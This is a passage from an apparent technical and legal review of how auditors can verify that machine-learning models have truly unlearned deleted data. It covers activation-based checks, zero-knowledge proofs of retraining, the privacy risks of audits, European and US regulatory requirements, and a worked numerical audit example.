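An auditor who sees only the model's outputs can run membership tests or question the model. A data owner can also plant a distinctive pattern in her records before training and later check whether the model still responds to it, as Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) describe in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, but this works only for records she marked in advance. All output checks have a more serious weakness. The developer controls the answers and, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, can pass the checks without removing anything. Even if the developer is honest, the result depends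 on which measure the auditor uses. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) found that every measure it evaluated missed at least one kind of stored information.

An auditor who can query the model from before and after the update can check whether its answers changed more on the forget set than on other data. *TAPE* (2025) bases an audit on such differences and doesn't require involvement in the original training. But a large change doesn't show that the new model is independent of the forget set, and a small change may be all that retraining without it would cause.

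Zhou and colleagues look inside the models instead. Their check, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), runs both models on the forget set and on an equal number of retained records. The auditor needs software that exposes the activations between layers, but not the weights, gradients or training log. For each record, RUV measures four changes:

- which units respond most strongly;
- the direction of the whole list of activations;
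- which other records have the most similar activations;
- how closely the record resembles others with the same label.

For the third measure, suppose a photograph has ten nearest neighbours before the update and ten afterwards, with six in common. The two lists contain 14 different photographs, so the score is 1 − 6/14, or 0.57.

RUV then subtracts the average change on the retained records from the average change on the forget set. It repeatedly shuffles which records count as forgotten to see how large a difference chance could produce. It accepts the update if the second-largest of the four standardised differences exceeds what the shuffles usually produce, so at least two of the four must exceed that level.

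The researchers tested RUV on image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a collection of faces. The table shows the share of updates RUV accepted. The last three rows are from tests on CIFAR-10 alone in which the researchers had the developer carry out only part of the request.

| Update | One class or person removed | 10% of records removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 99.5% | 96.0% |
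| Sharded training | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| Four approximate methods | 98.2% to 99.1% | 93.7% to 95.2% |
| Three quarters of the request | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| One quarter of the request | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| None of the request | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Averaged over methods and datasets, RUV's acceptance rates were 98.9% for whole classes and 94.9% for scattered records, 5 to 6 points above *TAPE*. RUV also rejected most updates that changed the model for other reasons. When the developer removed the wrong records, RUV rejected 97.6% of updates in tests on whole classes and 93.7% in tests on scattered records. One audit took about 4 seconds, compared with 91 seconds for a check that uses gradients.

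These figures count an acceptance as correct if the developer ran an unlearning method, regardless of how well it worked. RUV accepted 98.2% of class removals by SSD, one of the four approximate methods. Yet in the relearning test of Yong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 classifiers updated with SSD recovered the forgotten class much faster than retrained ones did. RUV also accepted most updates that left a quarter of the request undone. Its acceptance is therefore good evidence that an update targeted the requested records, but weaker evidence that it removed their influence. The check also assumes that the developer submits the real models and that the software reports their activations accurately. Zhou and colleagues leave extending it to text generators for later work.

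### Proving that a computation took place

An auditor can use cryptography to check the training process instead of trusting the developer's account of it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The developer first publishes commitments to the training data and the model. A commitment is a short code that hides the data but makes any later substitution detectable. The developer then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed model.

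Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, apply this to retraining. Each record i has a bit bᵢ, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it goes. Retraining uses the average gradient

Σ bᵢ · gᵢ / Σ bᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient for record i, so a record with a bit of 0 contributes nothing. The developer commits to the bits, and the person who asked for the removal checks and signs that commitment. Other people can't see which records went, or how many. Later proofs combine the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never return to 1.

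The proof also has to prevent the developer from picking convenient batches. Wang and colleagues draw the batches with a random function whose results anyone can verify. If one of 256 records is removed and each batch holds up to ten, this leaves 26 batches in each pass through the data, whereas a developer free to choose would have about 2.7 × 10^17 possible batches.

In one test on a desktop processor, proving a single training step took 0.94 seconds and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds, after a preparatory step of 8.9 seconds. The proof was 192 bytes. The test used a batch of 50 records and a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Checking time and proof size stay constant as training gets longer, but proving time grows with the number of steps. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours for a network with some 40 weights. If the time also grew in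 proportion to the number of weights, a network with 20,000 weights would need about 54 days, and a language model would take far too long to be practical. Other researchers have proposed running the update inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can attest to what it ran, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's maker.

A proof of execution doesn't show that the algorithm removes anything. A developer could prove that it ran two epochs of gradient ascent, and an audit might still detect the forget set in the resulting model. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that the developer retrained the model, and they leave approximate methods to future work. For a certified method, a proof of execution would supply the missing evidence that the developer followed the procedure. Thudi and colleagues argue that certified unlearning needs this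 kind of check.

The proof also doesn't cover data outside the commitment. The developer may have started from a pretrained network that had already learned from the record, or another customer may have contributed a copy of the record. Wang and colleagues propose a further proof that flags any record whose gradient is close to the removed record's gradient. How to handle the flagged records is an open question, because they may belong to other people, and someone could misuse removal requests to delete those people's data. The developer could also prove that a clean model exists but keep serving the old one to customers. To rule that out, the auditor has to check that the answers customers receive come from the committed model.

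### What an audit reveals about other people

An outside auditor may also be untrustworthy. Tang and colleagues study an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retained records. Their dishonest developer makes only a fraction η of the full weight change Δ that an honest update would make, releasing θ + η · Δ, where θ is the old weights and η is below 1. The auditor sends queries to try to detect the shortfall.

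For convex models updated with an influence-function step, they prove that the answer to any single query satisfies

membership signal ≥ κ · compliance signal − (√(1 − ρ²)/n) · ‖g‖ · ‖h‖

The compliance signal is the change in the answer due to the shortfall, and the membership signal is the change due to one particular retained record. The factor κ converts between the two, n is the number of training records, ‖g‖ is the size of that record's gradient, and ‖h‖ measures how sensitive the answer is to the weights. The alignment ρ is 1 when the record's gradient points the same way as the forget set's. The last term then vanishes, so any query that reveals the shortfall must also carry information about whether the retained record was in the training data.

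Suppose the forget set is one photograph, a near-identical one stays in the retain set, and each changes one of the model's answers by 0.02. If the developer carries out only half the update, that answer is off by 0.01. An auditor who can detect that error can also detect the 0.02 that depends on the retained photograph. With 100 such photographs in the forget set, the error is 100 times larger, so the auditor can use much coarser answers that reveal little about any one retained record. For a retained record unrelated to the forget set, the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality can be negative, in which case the theorem doesn't imply any leak. Tang and colleagues report that experiments on convex models support the result and that the same tension between auditing and privacy appears in non-convex models. The theorem covers only audits by query, so it doesn't apply to zero-knowledge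 proofs.

Giving the auditor both models creates further risks. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) shows that comparing them can expose whether a record is among those retained, and the comparison can also reveal who asked for deletion. Gulati and Wunder point out that deleted records are harder to pick out because they are usually rare. If a detector flags 90% of deleted records and 5% of others, and there are 100 others for each deleted one, only about 15% of the records it flags were deleted. Even so, they treat access to both models as reserved for an authorised auditor.

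*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) builds a system for language models around that separation. The provider keeps both the original and updated models and scores each answer by how much its average log-probability per token drops from the original to the updated one. If the scores don't separate the records requested for removal from the retained ones well, further training increases the drop to at least 6 for the requested records. A drop of 6 makes each token of an answer about 400 times less likely on average. The public never sees the scores. The deployed system drafts its answers with the original model, and if a draft's score indicates that it contains forgotten material, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the words that caused the problem.

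On the largest TOFU forget set, the average separation across eleven unlearning methods rose from 0.944 to 0.997 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A score for resistance to outside detection rose from 0.753 to 0.993. On the MUSE news articles, where forgotten and retained material overlap heavily, the system also rejected correct answers, and the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

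Separating audit access from public access is a sensible response to the privacy problem, but this version gives an outsider little evidence of removal. The provider computes the score and, where the signal was weak, trained the model to produce it. Customers still receive text generated by the original model, which learned from the deleted records, so the system suppresses the records' content but leaves their influence in place. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that anyone with the weights might use the widened difference to extract the data people had asked to delete, so the method is unsafe for models with public weights.

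## What should an auditor require before accepting a removal claim?

The evidence an auditor should require depends on what the claim is for. Developers often make removal claims to meet a legal duty, and regulators have so far defined that duty more clearly than the evidence needed to show it has been met.

### European data protection law

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR applies only in certain cases. When it does, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must delete the data without undue delay. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes two related duties. Article 16 requires controllers to correct inaccurate data, and Article 19 requires them to pass a request on to anyone they shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

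The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if nobody is likely to get personal data out of it by reasonable means, whether by attacking the model directly or asking it questions. That likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough.

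This standard concerns disclosure rather than influence, so evidence that a model is anonymous doesn't show that it matches a retrained one.

According to the opinion, passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks, and a public model may need harder tests than one that only employees can use. Authorities should look for records of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may conclude that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

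The opinion mentions unlearning only as an optional safeguard. When an authority finds that a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, it can order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI (2026) acknowledge that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. The draft says that if a model reveals sensitive data, such as someone's health or political opinions, the developer should stop the disclosure immediately, for example with a stronger output filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. It adds that unlearning may replace filters or retraining if algorithms can one day "guarantee deletion of specific data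 from a model". It doesn't define a guarantee, but test results alone would hardly qualify. A certificate with a small ε comes closer, though the proofs cover few deep networks. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary from Privacy World, objects that the draft doesn't always adjust its requirements to the technical limits it acknowledges.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), issued the same day, don't fill this gap because they explicitly give no guidance on legal duties to erase the original data. Regulators have also seen anonymisation misused as a substitute for deletion. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 enforcement exercise, many of the techniques controllers used were weak.

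National guidance is more practical. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* explains that the CNIL, the French authority, presents retraining and filters as two ways to respond to requests. But the CNIL accepts that retraining can cost too much, and Graßhoff and colleagues quote its view that "the request for erasure may in principle be rejected" in such a case. They contrast this with Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 entitles people to demand full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. Certified unlearning is an exception to that last claim, but no usable certificate exists for most large models.

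### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In the Cambridge Analytica case, as Mintz (2024) recounts, the order covered any algorithm derived even partly from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to destroy all models developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected data. CyberScoop describes a later order that required Amazon's security camera company, Ring, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

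An approximately unlearned model would probably not satisfy the Everalbum wording, because the company would still have developed it partly with the forbidden data. A model retrained from scratch on other data would satisfy it. Under the order, no one has to measure what remains in a model, but someone still has to show that no copy survives. Mintz cites the company's own compliance report as confirmation that it had deleted the models.

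FTC orders to delete data and algorithms may become rarer. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador counted such deletion among "the more extreme measures".

None of the guidance or orders described here accepts approximate unlearning as equivalent to erasure, and none specifies a value of ε or a test score that an update must reach. The EDPB's 2024 opinion comes closest to setting such a requirement by listing attacks that a model claimed to be anonymous should withstand, including membership inference and training data reconstruction. Graßhoff and colleagues also find no standard way to verify approximate unlearning.

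### When removal misses the legal aim

Even perfect removal may not solve the problem that led to the request. Bogen and colleagues argue that developers and policymakers often confuse removing data from a model with controlling what it produces. An output filter doesn't undo a company's use of someone's data without her consent, and retraining without her records may not stop the model from revealing things about her, as in the case of the hospital patient.

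CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can produce images that resemble Mickey Mouse. Its training data included people's own photographs that showed the character. A developer who removed every official Disney image could therefore make a true removal claim and still be accused of copyright infringement.

Even a true claim that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge doesn't guarantee that nobody will misuse the model. A user can supply the missing information in a prompt, and the model may work out a dangerous formula from ordinary chemistry.

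Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full compliance, so they recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. This is a sensible basis for deciding on a fine, but an auditor should report effort and outcome separately, because the records may still influence the model even after a developer has done everything reasonable to remove them.

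### Evidence for each type of claim

The table lists what an auditor could require for each type of removal claim. It combines the methods that performed best in the experiments described so far, but no authority has adopted it.

| | Influence of listed records | Knowledge or capability | Single association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "On these tests, this model matches models retrained without these records, within this tolerance." | "With these attacks and this much computation, testers recover no more of this topic than from a model that never learned it." | "This model no longer gives this answer to these questions, including reworded, reversed and implied ones." |
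| Reference | Several models retrained with different random seeds | A model trained on filtered data or, failing that, similar facts the model never learned | A model that never learned the fact or, failing that, unlearned facts that are equally hard to guess |
| Tests | Loss on each record, membership inference, relearning | Rewording, repeated sampling, rounding the weights, relearning on separate facts | Rewording, reversed and implied questions, reading the inner layers |
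| Utility checks | Retained and fresh data, with results for subgroups | General ability and harmless neighbouring topics | Neighbouring facts and general ability, after all edits so far |
| Access | Both models, the training data and the code | The weights, or permission to sample freely and fine-tune | Weights from before and after, and the edit's key and target value |
| Pass threshold, set in advance | Within the retrained models' range, on average and for individual records | Recovery no more than a stated margin above the reference | Old answer recovered no more often than from the reference, within a stated margin |
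| What would refute it | A trace of the records that retrained models lack, or a copy left in the training data | Relearning some facts restores others better than it does in the reference | Any question or probe that recovers the old answer more often than from the reference |

A removal claim should identify the exact model it covers, for example by a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the model's weights). Results from other models can't replace tests of the released one.

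Closed-form edits of single associations fit Article 16 (rectification) better than Article 17 (erasure). A person whose address is wrong wants the model to give the right one, so the edit is meant to replace the answer. The auditor still has to check that the old address doesn't return when someone rewords the question.

If comparison facts have to stand in for a model trained on filtered data, the auditor should report only that specified attacks failed.

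### Rules to settle before testing

The auditor and developer should agree on the tests and thresholds before anyone examines the updated model. They should also confirm that retrained models pass and the original model fails.

The auditor should also report the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a failure of a given size. The auditor can measure this directly by building a model with a known failure, for instance by retraining with a quarter of the forget set still included, and checking whether the test rejects it.

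Developers should disclose failed tests and abandoned settings too. Suppose a bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, a developer who tries 20 such updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass, and could report only that one. The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping some test questions secret until the developer commits to a final model.

An auditor should also set separate limits on how much the update may damage the model. Graßhoff and colleagues note that performance can deteriorate sharply as a developer unlearns more data, and that the loss may mainly affect certain groups of people. This can conflict with the GDPR's fairness principle and with the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to maintain appropriate accuracy. Overall accuracy could hide such a loss, so the auditor needs results for subgroups.

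A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. After compressing the model or training it further, the developer should repeat at least the tests that need little compute, and should compress or further train the retrained references in the same way for comparison. The EDPB's web-scraping draft also calls for regular checks that safeguards still work.

Other companies may have built models on the old version, and updating the original doesn't change these derived models. Graßhoff and colleagues call them "models in the dark" because people usually don't know which earlier models a product comes from, and companies seldom know who is more than one step away in the chain. The developer should therefore list the copies and derived models it knows about and report whom it has notified.

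### An example with 200 records

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a public language model on 10,000 customer messages. Forty customers then ask the company to remove theirs, 200 messages in all. The company runs an approximate unlearning method, which uses a twentieth as much computation as the original fine-tuning, and claims it has removed the 200 messages. All the numbers are invented.

**Checks that need no retraining.** The auditor first searches the other 9,800 messages and finds 12 that quote one of the removed messages. The company must either add them to the forget set or state that the claim doesn't cover them. In this example, it states the exclusion. The auditor also asks whether the company started from the public model or from an earlier version that had already learned from the 200 messages.

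Some of the messages contain random ten-digit account numbers. A model that was never trained on a particular number would produce it about once in ten billion tries. If the updated model completes one correctly and the number appears nowhere in the retained data, this is strong evidence against the removal claim, even without a retrained model for comparison. If it completes none, the auditor learns much less, since the original model may never have memorised the numbers.

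The auditor also measures the average loss on the 200 messages, which rose from 1.20 before the update to 1.58 after it. This shows that the update affected those messages, but not whether it went far enough.

**A few retraining runs.** To find the right target, the auditor fine-tunes the public model on the 9,800 retained messages several times with different random seeds. The average loss on the 200 messages is 1.60, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. If the results follow a bell curve, a further retrained model should fall within

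1.60 ± t · 0.02 · √(1 + 1/k)

The range holds 95% of the time, where k is the number of runs and t is a standard factor that accounts for estimating the spread from only a few runs. The table shows the range for different values of k, assuming the average and standard deviation stay the same.

| Retraining runs | Accepted distance from 1.60 | As a share of the 0.40 gap between original and retrained models |
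|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 12% |

Going from two runs to five makes the test about five times as precise, but going from five to ten helps little. With five runs, the auditor accepts an average loss between 1.54 and 1.66. The updated model passes at 1.58, and the original fails at 1.20. The test would detect a remaining 15% of the gap only about half the time, but would detect 30% more than nine times in ten.

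To check this in practice, the auditor does a sixth run, retraining with 50 of the 200 messages still included. The resulting model should have an average loss of about 1.50, and the test should reject it.

An auditor should require **results for each record**, because the average could hide a serious failure. Suppose ten messages have losses 1.3 below their retrained averages, while the other 190 have losses 0.05 above theirs. The overall average is still 1.58. If those ten messages came from two customers, the company would have failed to remove the data of both.

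Five runs can expose such large discrepancies but can't distinguish small ones from chance. After a perfect removal, any one message has a one in six chance of having a lower loss in the updated model than in all five retrained ones. About 33 of the 200 messages would do so by chance. If the auditor doesn't assume a distribution for the losses, a 5% test on a single message requires 19 retrained models. Testing all 200 with a 5% overall chance of a false alarm would require 3,999. In practice the auditor has to assume a distribution, such as a bell curve, and should state that assumption.

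A relearning test adds little computation. The auditor briefly trains the updated model and a retrained one on the messages from 20 of the customers, then compares how well each model predicts the messages from the other 20. The auditor splits the data by customer rather than by message because one message from a person can reveal what is in another.

The auditor has now used six fine-tuning runs to check an update that saved the company 95% of one run. Any of the five clean models could have replaced the updated model. For a single request on a model of this size, the company should retrain instead.

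It would still have to show that it did. If it supplies the data, code, settings and random seeds, the auditor can repeat the run once, for two runs in total, and check that the weights agree apart from rounding differences. The auditor also has to confirm that the 200 messages are absent from the supplied data.

The CNIL allows companies that keep receiving requests to retrain periodically and handle many requests at once, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Until the next retraining, a company can use an approximate update or a filter to reduce disclosure, as long as it describes the measure as temporary.

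Repeating the fine-tuning would not be enough if the 200 messages were also in the public model's pretraining data. Their influence from pretraining would remain, and the company couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining even once. The auditor would have no model trained without the messages to compare against, and could support only a narrower claim about the fine-tuning stage or about specified attacks.

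**What the auditor may write.** The conclusion should go no further than the evidence:

| Evidence | Conclusion the auditor can sign |
|---|---|
| Only the checks without retraining, with nothing found | "The listed attacks did not extract the records. The auditor did not test whether the records still influence the model." |
| Five retrained models, with all agreed tests passed | "On these tests, the model fell within the range of five models retrained without the 200 records. The average-loss test could easily miss a remaining effect smaller than 15% of the original gap." |
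| Ten records far outside the retrained range | "The evidence contradicts the removal claim for these ten records." |
| The company retrained, and the auditor reproduced the run | "The company fine-tuned this model from the named public model without the 200 records. This conclusion does not cover the public model's own training data." |

Only the last of these supports the claim that the company left the records out of the fine-tuning. In the second case, the auditor knows only that the model resembles a clean one on the tests, which may be enough for the purpose.

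### Smaller developers and low-risk deletions

Requiring all of this for every deletion would be excessive. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a small model to sort its email, and a customer asks the shop to remove an ordinary order confirmation. Thousands of similar messages remain, so retraining without that one would probably barely change the model. Even a perfect audit would then have very little to detect, and doing six retraining runs instead of one would not protect the customer any better.

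An audit can expose other people's data, and Graßhoff and colleagues also point out that Article 11 of the GDPR limits collecting extra information just to identify someone. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* adds that a developer that can't identify the people in its data need not keep the training data just to answer their requests. An auditor who always demanded the full dataset would penalise developers for deleting data they no longer needed.

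The law already allows for proportionality. The factors that the EDPB's opinion lists for corrective orders are the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the remedy. The shop may only need to delete the stored message, leave it out of the next scheduled retraining, try to extract any distinctive details from the model, and keep a dated record of these steps. Health records, models with public weights, and dangerous knowledge justify the fuller set of tests.

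The cost of retraining alone is a poor reason for an auditor to accept weaker evidence, because retraining costs most for the largest models, whose developers are often the best able to pay. Graßhoff and colleagues warn of a similar loophole if developers can too easily refuse requests by arguing that they can't identify a person within a model. Risk is a better guide than company size to how much evidence to require, and many small developers have models they can retrain in an afternoon.

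A developer who lacks the resources to produce strong evidence can make a weaker claim. For example, the shop can truthfully tell its customer that it has deleted the message from its files, that the current model may still reflect it, and that the next version will not use it.
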